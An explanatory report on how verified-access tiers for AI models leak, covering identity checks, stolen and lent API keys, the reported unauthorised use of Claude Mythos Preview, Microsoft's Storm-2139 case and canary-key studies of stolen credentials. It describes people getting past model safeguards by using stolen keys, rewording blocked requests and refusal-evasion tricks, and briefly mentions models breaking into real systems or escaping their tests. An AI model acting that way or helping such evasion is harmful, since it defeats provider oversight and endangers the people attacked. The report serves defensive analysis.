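# How verified-access tiers for AI models break down in practice

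## What verified access to an AI model is and how it can leak

A verified-access tier offers a stronger model, or one with fewer restrictions, to people and organisations that have passed an identity or eligibility check. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tiers, mainly for computer security work. If an ordinary customer asks for working attack code against a software flaw, the model will often refuse. A vetted user may get the code under an exemption, because proving that a flaw is exploitable is part of a security tester's job.

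Verified access protects people only as long as the exemption stays with those who passed the check. Gun shops, pharmacies and banks have long faced the same problem with what they provide after a check. The failure is usually called diversion, which means transferring something lawfully obtained through a check to someone who did not pass it.

### Why companies build verified tiers

Defenders and attackers do much of the same security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer may send before fixing a product and an attacker may send with stolen code. A filter that reads only the request cannot tell the two apart, so a single rule for everyone either blocks the programmer or helps the attacker. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access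 Control* (2026) and note that it extends beyond computing, since the knowledge behind vaccines overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons.

One solution is to consider who is asking, which the request itself does not show. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. In *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Axios described the change as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the sensitive abilities.

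The argument for giving defenders fuller or earlier access is called differential access. It rests on the premise that refusals only delay attackers, who can turn to open-weight models (models whose files anyone may download and alter), steal a model, or, if they work for a state, build one. One company's refusals then mainly restrict people who follow its terms, leaving them to face attack methods they never had a chance to practise against. OpenAI reasoned similarly in February 2026. It expected many cyber-capable models from different providers soon, and it wanted defenders to have its own first.

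A verified-access tier works only if defenders use their access to make repairs, which a hospital with two IT staff may not be able to do, and if the exemption doesn't leak before their intended head start is over. If it reaches attackers in the first week, they get a permissive model sooner than they would have through open weights, and the tier does harm that refusing everyone would have avoided. The case for tiers therefore depends on how quickly exemptions leak.

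Another objection is that formal checks are unfair because they suit firms with certificates and lawyers better than a lone volunteer. OpenAI responded in April by relying on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planning to automate them over time, because it did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

### How a tier works, step by step

The details differ between companies and change often, but the sequence is much the same.

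Verified access begins with an application in which the customer describes the work. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an owner or administrator applies once for the whole organisation. Higher tiers require more evidence. A small penetration-testing firm (one that clients pay to break into their systems) without the usual accreditations must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent redacted report, work contract or client reference. Anthropic takes the applicant's word on other points, such as whether the firm runs background checks on its staff.

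The provider then checks the applicant's identity before granting access. Banks call this kind of check know your customer, or KYC, and it usually involves an identity document and a live image of the face. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical government photo ID and a phone for a live selfie, and organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic refuses photocopies and employee badges. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI also checks signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

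*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a post on Helton's personal site, compares Anthropic's programme with the three parts of a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) process: identify the customer, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like, and look harder at risky customers. The comparison is weakest for the second part, because a bank compares customers with their own past activity, while a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests and replies, mostly assesses the current request. Someone who steals an account and asks the same sort of questions as its owner may therefore not stand out.

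Companies also use KYC for purposes other than granting exemptions. In 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted its newest models. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, from the analyst firm Forrester, listed likely reasons, including blocking developers from hostile countries, preventing theft of the models, and matching real people to harmful prompts that slip past the safeguards. Biometric Update reported that one ID could verify only one organisation in 90 days. That rule slows anyone trying to verify many firms with one passport, but it doesn't address lending.

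After approval, the company records the exemption against an account or part of one. On Anthropic's Team plans, every user in the organisation gets it. On its larger plans, an administrator assigns it to a role or workspace. OpenAI treats verification as only one part of eligibility and may also require a separate review or a list of assigned users. In one forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held OpenAI's exemption since April describes moving to a new account, passing the identity check again, and failing to regain the exemption. This is a single complaint, but it fits a system that attaches approval to accounts rather than people.

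For programs, the mark works through the API key, a secret string that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. When a program sends a request with the key, the company's server looks up the key's project, applies that project's permissions and adds the cost to its bill. The request needs no password or face check, so anyone who has the key can use it. OpenAI writes in its troubleshooting guide that access follows the approved project, so a key from that project carries the exemption. The request must also turn on the cyber setting, but OpenAI publishes its name. For GPT-6 Cyber, a model that needs its own approval, OpenAI accepts requests only from listed internet addresses, which ties the key to a network.

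A company can either make its ordinary model refuse less for approved customers or give them a different model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Some limits remain in both cases. Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still get refusals.

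Refusal training and classifiers leave a capability inside the model, where a determined user may coax it out. Roland and colleagues propose storing what a model learns from, say, cybersecurity papers in a small separate module, which the company can switch off for users who do not need it. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off the module made them perform much like models that had never seen the material. The tested models are small by commercial standards, and the tests assumed an attacker with only a modest amount of data for retraining.

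Once the exemption takes effect, the company keeps logs. Anthropic requires data retention for enrolled users so that it can watch for misuse, though it lets some organisations keep an existing exception. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, so it has much less to inspect afterwards. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models for customers with these agreements and for those who come through another company's platform, because it sees less of who is using the model and why.

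The last step is review and, where needed, revocation, which withdraws access from an account, key, person or group. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a grant at any time. An individual who switches off OpenAI's required account security can lose the exemption while remaining identity-verified, and the account drops back to standard access. OpenAI has also removed access from a batch of accounts after finding a fault in its own verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that only a company that hosts its model can monitor, slow down or cut off users, and that publishing the weights gives up all of these controls. Even for a hosted model, the controls act on accounts and do not affect files that a user has already saved.

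None of these steps establishes who is typing at a given moment:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | A person matching the document was present that day | Who uses the account the next day |
| Registration, certificates, references | The employer exists and does security work | How each employee behaves |
| Password or hardware key at login | Someone has the means to log in | Whether that someone is the owner |
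| API key | The request came with a valid key | Who or what sent it |
| Logs | What the account asked for | Who asked, unless the pattern gives it away |

### Five routes out

The examples here are invented, but ordinary.

A freelance tester might lend her login to a friend whose own application is still pending, or rent it out by the month. Everything the company checked about her remains true, but someone else is using the model. Renting can reach many people at once through a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to an AI model through accounts the customers do not own. A government can also gain access by forcing a vetted firm to hand over its login.

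Unlike lending, theft happens without the owner's knowledge. For example, a developer might upload a script containing an API key to a public code site, where a stranger copies the key. The key still works for both of them, and the developer may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. Security professionals use the term LLM-jacking for criminals' use of stolen keys, logins or cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense.

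The identity check can also fail. Someone can buy a scan of a stranger's passport, print a convincing ID card, and use software to put the stranger's face over his own during the selfie. The company's records then show a normal vetted user, and there is no rightful account owner to notice odd activity and complain.

A dishonest employee of a vetted firm can misuse its access without forging anything. For example, a tester might spend his evenings using that access to look for security holes in the systems of a company that once fired him. Stronger logins would not stop him, because he is the person the firm authorized to use the model.

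Finally, verified users can keep their access to themselves but pass on what the model produces. For example, a consultant might have the model write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a client, who then posts it in a chat group. Anthropic's rules for client work address this by requiring firms to get separate approval. In a managed service, a firm's customers may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Large numbers of outputs can also be used for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it gains some of the original model's abilities.

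Providers consider the risk of diversion before they approve anyone. Under the October 2026 edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation down because of the risk that others will divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, where it sees a higher risk that they will pass the abilities on.

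Real cases mix these routes, as when an employee sells a colleague's password. The first step by which access leaks then matters most for prevention, and the later steps determine how far the exemption spreads.

### Four measures

Four measures can be used to compare cases as different as a stolen key and a diverted prescription. Time to first leak is the time from the opening of the exemption to its first use by someone it was not meant for. The number of unintended holders is how many used it without being entitled to. Detection time is the time from the first unauthorised use to the moment the provider or owner notices it. The remainder is whatever remains in unauthorised hands after revocation.

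Suppose a firm receives its exemption on 1 March. On 11 March an employee publishes a key by accident, and a stranger uses it the same day and shares it with 39 others. The firm notices its bill on 14 March and cancels the key that evening. The time to first leak is ten days, the number of unintended holders is 40, and the detection time is three days. If two of the 40 saved working exploits, the remainder is those exploits plus anything the group learnt.

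Each measure can mislead. Time to first leak can be measured only if somebody notices a leak, so a tier with no reported leak may be secure or may have poor detection. A count of accounts can understate or overstate the number of people involved, because one relay account may serve hundreds of people and one reseller may own hundreds of accounts. A colleague with a properly assigned seat does not count as an unintended holder, even though nobody checked his passport. Detection time depends on who was looking, and a company that hears of a leak from a journalist learns little about its own monitoring. The remainder is the hardest to measure, since it can consist of other live keys, saved files, or a second model trained on the outputs, and cancelling the original account recovers none of these.

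### The limit of the evidence

Most figures on stolen and resold AI access concern ordinary accounts, which have no exemption. No provider appears to have published the share of its verified accounts that reached unintended users. The figures for ordinary accounts probably apply better to stolen keys than to resold accounts. Thieves who scan public code find keys the same way whatever access the keys give, but the price and supply of resold accounts depend on what the accounts can do.

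A verified tier is likely to leak less than ordinary access because fewer people have it. Anthropic, for example, caps its two upper tiers at 75 and 25 approved users per organisation, though its lowest tier has no default limit. Verified users have also given their names and have something to lose, and the provider keeps more of their data and sets stricter rules for logins and keys.

A tier with few holders, or with a very low leak rate per holder, can still be likely to leak. If each holder has an independent chance *p* of leaking the exemption in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *N* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is about 53% for 75 holders with a 1% chance each, and above 99% for 5,000 holders with a 0.1% chance each. The rates are invented and real leaks are not independent, but 5,000 holders is a plausible number, since OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its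 programme to thousands of individuals.

More leaks can be expected because a verified login is worth more to a buyer than an ordinary one, which gives thieves a reason to target vetted users and vetted users a reason to sell. For now, that premium is limited where the ordinary model has the same ability but refuses to use it, because a buyer can try to find a prompt that gets past the refusal instead. If companies adopted something like the switchable modules of Roland and colleagues, that alternative would mostly disappear, and verified logins would become more valuable to steal.

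## Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview from its first day

The closest known case to a leak from a verified-access tier involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic shared with about 50 chosen organisations in April 2026. A handful of people outside that group reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced it. The few figures available are mostly dates and a rough head count, and nearly all of them come from one of the people involved.

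### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It wanted organisations that maintain important software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that AI models can now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview, almost always without human steering, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

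One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for a way to break into remote machines and had working attack code the next morning. Most of these claims are Anthropic's own, but there is some outside support. Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

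The model's skill at attack came with its general ability to write and reason about code. Anthropic therefore wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released such a model to everyone. In June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built good enough safeguards. Until someone did, the main protection was limiting who could use the model.

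Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic as launch partners. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. They could use it through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms. Anthropic picked these organisations itself, whereas customers apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into that programme's Specialized Access tier only in October.

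Anthropic did not publish how many people the list covered. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was probably thousands. A total of 3,000 would mean an average of 60 people per organisation, which is plausible for Microsoft or Google. If every partner had limited access to a team of six, the total would have been 300.

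### Two weeks of use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the story on 21 April, citing documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. A longer extract on a Slashdot discussion page of the same title shows that this person belonged to the group and had supplied part of its access.

The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. One member evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company, and had permission to use Anthropic models and software for that job. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, the group used this member's access, inferred where Anthropic hosted the new model, and got in. They then used the model regularly for two weeks. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that they had it before CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence.

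Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its vendors' environments. It said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

Beyond that, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the access. The best evidence that it happened is the live demonstration and screenshots that the member gave Bloomberg. The demonstration, in late April, can show that someone had a working connection then, but not when the connection began, how many people had used it or what they had asked for. The claims that access began on 7 April, that a "handful" of people used it and that they behaved well all rest on the word of one participant, who is well placed to know but also has reasons to make the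 group look clever and harmless. The same person claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

If the account is right, the time to first leak was zero days and there were only a few unintended holders. Anthropic knew by 21 April, so detection took at most 14 days. Anthropic has not published anything to suggest that its own monitoring found the group before a journalist did.

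It is also unclear whether several people shared one login. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* both report that the group used the member's credentials. The Bloomberg extract mentions only the member's access, which could include an arrangement that let the others in separately. Anthropic could end a shared login by cancelling one account, but a separate arrangement might take longer to find.

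### Harmless requests and monitoring

According to the source, the group ran no security-related prompts. Its members wanted to play with new models and used Mythos Preview for tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid being noticed by Anthropic.

If that is true, a classifier that looks for attack code had nothing to flag, because a request for a web page looks the same whether or not the sender is authorised. Anthropic's monitoring could have worked as designed and still missed two weeks of unauthorised use.

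Regardless of what a user asked for, Anthropic could also check whether the account had a reason to use this model, whether it was doing the evaluation work it was created for, and whether several people were using it at once. Only about 50 organisations were approved, so Anthropic could compare every request with the list. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from listed internet addresses, but that rule might not have helped here. If the group worked through the vendor's environment, its requests would have come from an address that Anthropic trusted.

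Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". He meant that the restricted release depended on people following rules, and that it failed at a contractor before the model's abilities mattered. One commenter on Slashdot guessed that Anthropic had used a single permission for all its pre-release models, including Mythos Preview. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain how someone with legitimate access to some models could reach one meant for other people.

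Monitoring for harmful requests may still have helped, because the group tried to stay hidden by not using the ability that made the model worth restricting. Such monitoring deters only people who would rather keep their access than use it for an attack. Someone who wanted a single working exploit could accept losing the account the next day, since Anthropic says the model can produce one overnight.

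### After the report

The group still had access when Bloomberg published. In late April, the AI news site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had ended their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have answered these questions since, and it has published no findings from its investigation. It probably closed the route soon after Bloomberg's report, since it hosts the model and can withdraw a vendor's permissions, but no date is public.

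Neither Anthropic's June announcement nor the project's page, which the company updated in October, mentions the incident. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic did not explain what those requirements were or whether the April report had influenced them.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged a failure of operational security in incidents where its models broke into real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One cause was a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. The outsiders' access in April also came through a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models, though no public information connects the two cases.

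Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October also warns in general terms about outsiders or insiders gaining access to the company's data and models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports incidents from the filing, which are again cases of models escaping their tests.

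If the source told the truth, the group probably has little left from its use of Mythos Preview. It used the model on someone else's servers and, as far as anyone has reported, never had a copy, so cutting the connection would have left its members with some websites and a few screenshots. The larger risk is the other unreleased models, because the group may have kept access to them if Anthropic closed only the route to Mythos Preview.

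### Whether a leak was bound to happen

"It was bound to happen," Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez, adding that each new member of the group made a leak more likely. The table tests this with the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* people who each leak independently with a yearly chance *p*. It covers the two head counts above and 12,000 people, which would be the total after the June expansion for 200 organisations with 60 users each.

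| People with access | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 12,000 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If we assume each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, Lindner is nearly right for 3,000 people but wrong for 300. The risk depends roughly on the expected number of leaks, which is the number of people times each person's chance of causing one. A group ten times as large is therefore about equally safe only if each member is a tenth as likely to cause a leak. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10% among 3,000 people, each person's chance would have to be under about 1 in 28,000.

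These chances cover a whole year, but the reported leak came on the first day. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, 3,000 people with a 0.1% chance each have a 0.8% chance of a leak on day one and about 11% in the first two weeks. For a first-day leak to have a 50% chance, each person would need a yearly chance of about 8%, which is implausibly high for staff at large companies. The case therefore fits better with a group that was already hunting for unreleased models and had a member with real permissions than with occasional leaks by careless or disloyal users throughout the year.

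Another reason to doubt the assumption of independence is that people who share a weak system can leak together. If 3,000 users could leak only through one common fault, and that fault had a 0.1% chance of opening in a year, the chance of any leak would be 0.1% instead of 95%, but the leak could involve all of them. The chance also varies between people. An average of 0.1% may combine thousands of users who would never share anything with a few who belong to a forum for that purpose.

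Publicity can raise the risk from everyone with access at once, since it gives outsiders a reason to approach them. Tim Mackey, head of software supply chain risk strategy at Black Duck Software, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had worked as a challenge, much like a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts compete to break into a system. Outsiders could have known of the model before the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune was the first to report its existence, after a security lapse exposed details in a publicly accessible database.

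Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have the model if a random Discord forum did. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a post on a technology blog, extends the suspicion to Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence. The worry is reasonable because an intelligence service can pay or threaten a contractor, which gives it more ways in than a group of hobbyists has. Neither Lindner nor the post offered direct evidence. In June, however, suspicions that a China-linked group had reached the later Mythos 5 led to restrictions, and Anthropic took that model offline, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

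Daring Fireball also argued that either the model is as dangerous as Anthropic claims and the lapse is enormous, or the lapse hardly matters and Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the seriousness of the lapse also depends on who got in. A dangerous model does little damage when people use it to build websites, and their restraint is not evidence that the model is weak. The flaws that Mozilla patched are better evidence of what it can do.

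Lindner also counted the wrong people when he reasoned from the thousands of staff at the partner companies. No report traces this leak to a partner. It came through a contractor whose job was evaluating Anthropic's models, and who therefore had permissions that predated the programme, or at least did not depend on it. Limiting Glasswing to 50 organisations, or to five, would not have changed that person's access. The *n* in the formula should include everyone at Anthropic's vendors who could reach its unreleased models, and Anthropic has not published that number.

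## Stolen API keys and hijacked accounts

The group that used Mythos Preview needed a member with real permissions, but people who search public websites for API keys need no insider. The owner of a stolen key may not learn of the theft for weeks. The best-documented case involves Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Most of the other evidence concerns ordinary AI accounts or general cloud keys that had no exemption.

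### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, who heads Microsoft's AI incident team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. His team cancelled the key but soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board, Microsoft recounted in May 2025. The company calls the people behind the scheme Storm-2139.

The keys belonged to several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, the company said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained them all. But in a public post, Steven Masada, a lawyer in its Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the group had scraped exposed credentials from public websites (Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*). Scraping probably explains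 many of the keys, although the complaint also says that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. A user typed a description of a picture into a simple program, which passed it to a relay. Together, the two programs attached a stolen key, sent the request to Azure, saved the picture on a computer in Virginia and returned it to the user. The user did not have to find a key or write any code.

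According to Microsoft, the network made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint lists seven users, four of whom made such images. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access but do not appear to have broken any content rule. A filter for prohibited pictures would have missed those three, just as a filter for attack code would have missed the hobbyists with Mythos Preview.

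There were probably many more than seven unintended holders. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users. The sender was accusing other members of the network, and Microsoft published the email without vouching for the figure. Even if the figure were ten times too high, the complaint would list only about 2% of that relay's users.

Azure OpenAI was closer to a verified-access tier than an ordinary chatbot account is. Microsoft set eligibility criteria for the whole service and required further approval before customers could fully control its content filters. A key stolen from a customer with that approval could have exempted the thieves from the filters. Microsoft has not said whether the group had such a key, but the group's users kept rewording blocked requests and sharing ways to get past the filters, which would have been pointless with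 the filters off. The stolen keys therefore got the group past the eligibility check but not the filters.

Microsoft also let some approved customers switch off abuse monitoring, and it stored no prompts or images from those who did. It kept everyone else's for up to 30 days.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024, almost five months after it discovered the thefts (CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). The complaint stayed under seal until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). In the meantime, the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

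The seizure and the publicity also led members of the network to blame each other, post the lawyers' personal details online and send in tips. This evidence helped Microsoft name four defendants in February 2025, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two suspects in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

It is harder to tell how much unauthorised use the seizure stopped. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases, Microsoft claims to have cut off the group's revenue but gives no usage figures from before and after. For Storm-1152, a seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, the list reports a fall of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups. It also mentions prison sentences and arrests in some other cases, but no judgment or arrest for Storm-2139.

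Seizing a website also leaves copies of the software in circulation. The relay's code was in public repositories, and the complaint describes versions that worked with Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services. Microsoft could cancel its own customers' keys, but a relay using stolen Google keys could keep running until Google or its customers acted.

### How keys and logins get loose

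Many keys leak because their owners accidentally publish them in code, and thieves run programs that search public code sites for anything that looks like a key.

An xAI employee leaked an API key in 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). GitGuardian, which sells detection of leaked credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. These included unreleased versions of xAI's Grok, and some appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data.

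The xAI key gave access to 60 models because it carried the employee's own permissions, just as a key from an approved project carries that project's exemption. Requiring a hardware security key at login would not have helped, since API requests skip the login. The owner can limit the damage in advance by giving each program an API key that works only for the model it needs, which in this case would have exposed just one model.

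Copies of a published key also spread beyond the owner's control. In one case from Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets*, someone pasted code containing a working Amazon cloud key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public collection of chats that had about 18 copies. An earlier Truffle Security scan found one key 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains (SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*). Deleting the original page would have done almost nothing, and the owner's only real remedy was to cancel the key.

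Attackers steal other keys with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, browser cookies and files from infected computers. The data taken from one computer is called a log. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 Windows devices infected by one infostealer, Lumma, between March and May 2025. The security company Hudson Rock found that infostealers now specifically target the folders of AI coding tools, including a Claude configuration file that held an API key (Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*).

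A log may also contain a session token, which a website stores in the browser to keep the user logged in. If the token still works, it can be more useful to a thief than an API key. Someone with a stolen Claude API key can run up charges and may reach files uploaded to the key's workspace, but cannot open the owner's chat history. A stolen browser session could open conversations, uploads and projects. A vetted security tester's conversations might include working exploits and notes on clients' weaknesses, so the thief could get material produced under the exemption without sending the model any requests.

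Thieves can also reach AI models by breaking into a company's cloud account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer AI models alongside ordinary servers and storage, so a key that a company created for its website may also give access to the models. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Peleg Cabra of the security vendor Entro writes that the thieves target credentials that belong to programs instead of people. These credentials have no human user who might notice something strange when logging in.

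Victims may not be able to reconstruct what happened. The security company Permiso investigated hijacked Amazon accounts in 2024 and found that none of the owners had turned on full logging of AI use, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). By default, Amazon's logs left out both the prompts and the replies, so the owners could know that somebody had used a model at their expense but not what for.

### How fast thieves act, and how slowly owners do

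Researchers use decoy keys, also called canary keys, to measure how quickly keys are stolen. The decoys look real but serve only to raise an alarm, so any use of one means somebody has taken it.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports the fastest of these measurements, from six days of watching a group of fake web servers. Six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 decoy Amazon credentials and tried to use them on the cheapest model in Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, within ten seconds of each theft. This measures how quickly an automated thief uses a stolen key, not how long an exposed key goes unfound. The six machines may also have had a single operator, in which case the 53 thefts show the speed of only one thief.

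Permiso's experiment comes closer to measuring the whole interval. In 2024 its researchers deliberately leaked one of their own Amazon keys on the code site GitHub, with full logging turned on, and someone picked it up within minutes. The experiment covered only one key, and Permiso sells security services, but because the key worked, the logs showed what the thief used it for. The thief was running an AI sex-chat service for paying or non-paying visitors to another website, and used well-known tricks to get around the models' refusals. Permiso's *Exploiting hosted models* adds that a small share of the chats involved child sexual exploitation.

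A leaked key can also carry a lot of traffic. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarises a study in which researchers deliberately leaked one OpenAI key, which then served 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million words). The same researchers sent decoy Amazon credentials through 428 routers, services that pass requests on to AI models, and 17 of the 400 free routers used the credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* also reports this second finding. None of these tests involved an exemption.

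Owners are much slower to act. GitGuardian's system warned the xAI employee about the exposed key on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. The code repository disappeared within hours of that message. KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI cancelled the key, which was the step needed to stop anyone who had already copied it from using it.

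Vendors' counts suggest that such long exposure is common. Truffle Security found 11,496 working keys to AI providers in 1,210 public datasets used for training AI models. Collecting and publishing a dataset takes time, so many of these keys had probably been public for weeks or months when Truffle tested them. Truffle's count leaves out keys that owners had already cancelled, so it doesn't give the share of leaked keys that survive. Truffle's earlier scan, from February 2025, has the same limit. It found roughly 12,000 live keys and passwords of all kinds in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web.

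Truffle estimated that thieves could use the keys it found to take at least $920,000 of AI use a year. That averages about $80 for each of the 11,496 keys, which is less than one might expect given that one key served 100 million tokens. A few keys with large budgets may account for most of the total. The estimate also covers only the price of the computing, and a thief who wanted an exemption might value a key with a $5 spending limit as highly as one with no limit.

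### Two million bait requests

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tested another way secrets could leak, through the companies that host AI models or pass on requests to them. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million requests containing secret web links or decoy logins (The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*). Each secret went into one request to one provider, so if anyone used it, Moore knew which request that person had seen. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers to find out which route had leaked.

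Moore found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting companies, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Thieves made tens of thousands of requests with hundreds of the decoy Amazon keys, using some within hours. Some thieves tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock. A host had rejected some of the leaked requests before they reached a model, so Moore inferred that the thieves were copying data where requests enter the host's systems. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and thieves were still using the decoys in November (Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*).

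Three hosts published their own explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* relates:

| Host | Its explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
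| Novita | A faulty setting sent some requests on to MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the model | 28 May to 11 November |

ENTER.CO names these three as the hosts that OpenRouter, a large reseller of AI access, removed from its platform, but Network Security Magazine writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the companies removed. Both outlets report that OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 of its routes and adopted Moore's method for its own checks.

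Novita's error led to a different problem. Someone or something opened the secret links in more than half of the requests that reached MiniMax between July and October, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. MiniMax said that its security system had stored the links and opened some automatically to check for threats, and that it had not kept full conversations. This could explain the visits from Singapore two or three days after each request. It does not obviously explain why one link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Neither finding proves that anyone stole the links.

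Moore's design gives strong evidence that a particular route leaked, because a secret sent only once has few other ways to escape. It gives weaker evidence that the other routes were safe, because a thief who copied a request but never tried the key would have left no trace. It also doesn't give a leak rate for customers. If thieves used 500 of two million decoys, or one in 4,000, a customer who sent everything to a compromised host could still have had most of it stolen, while a customer of another host lost nothing.

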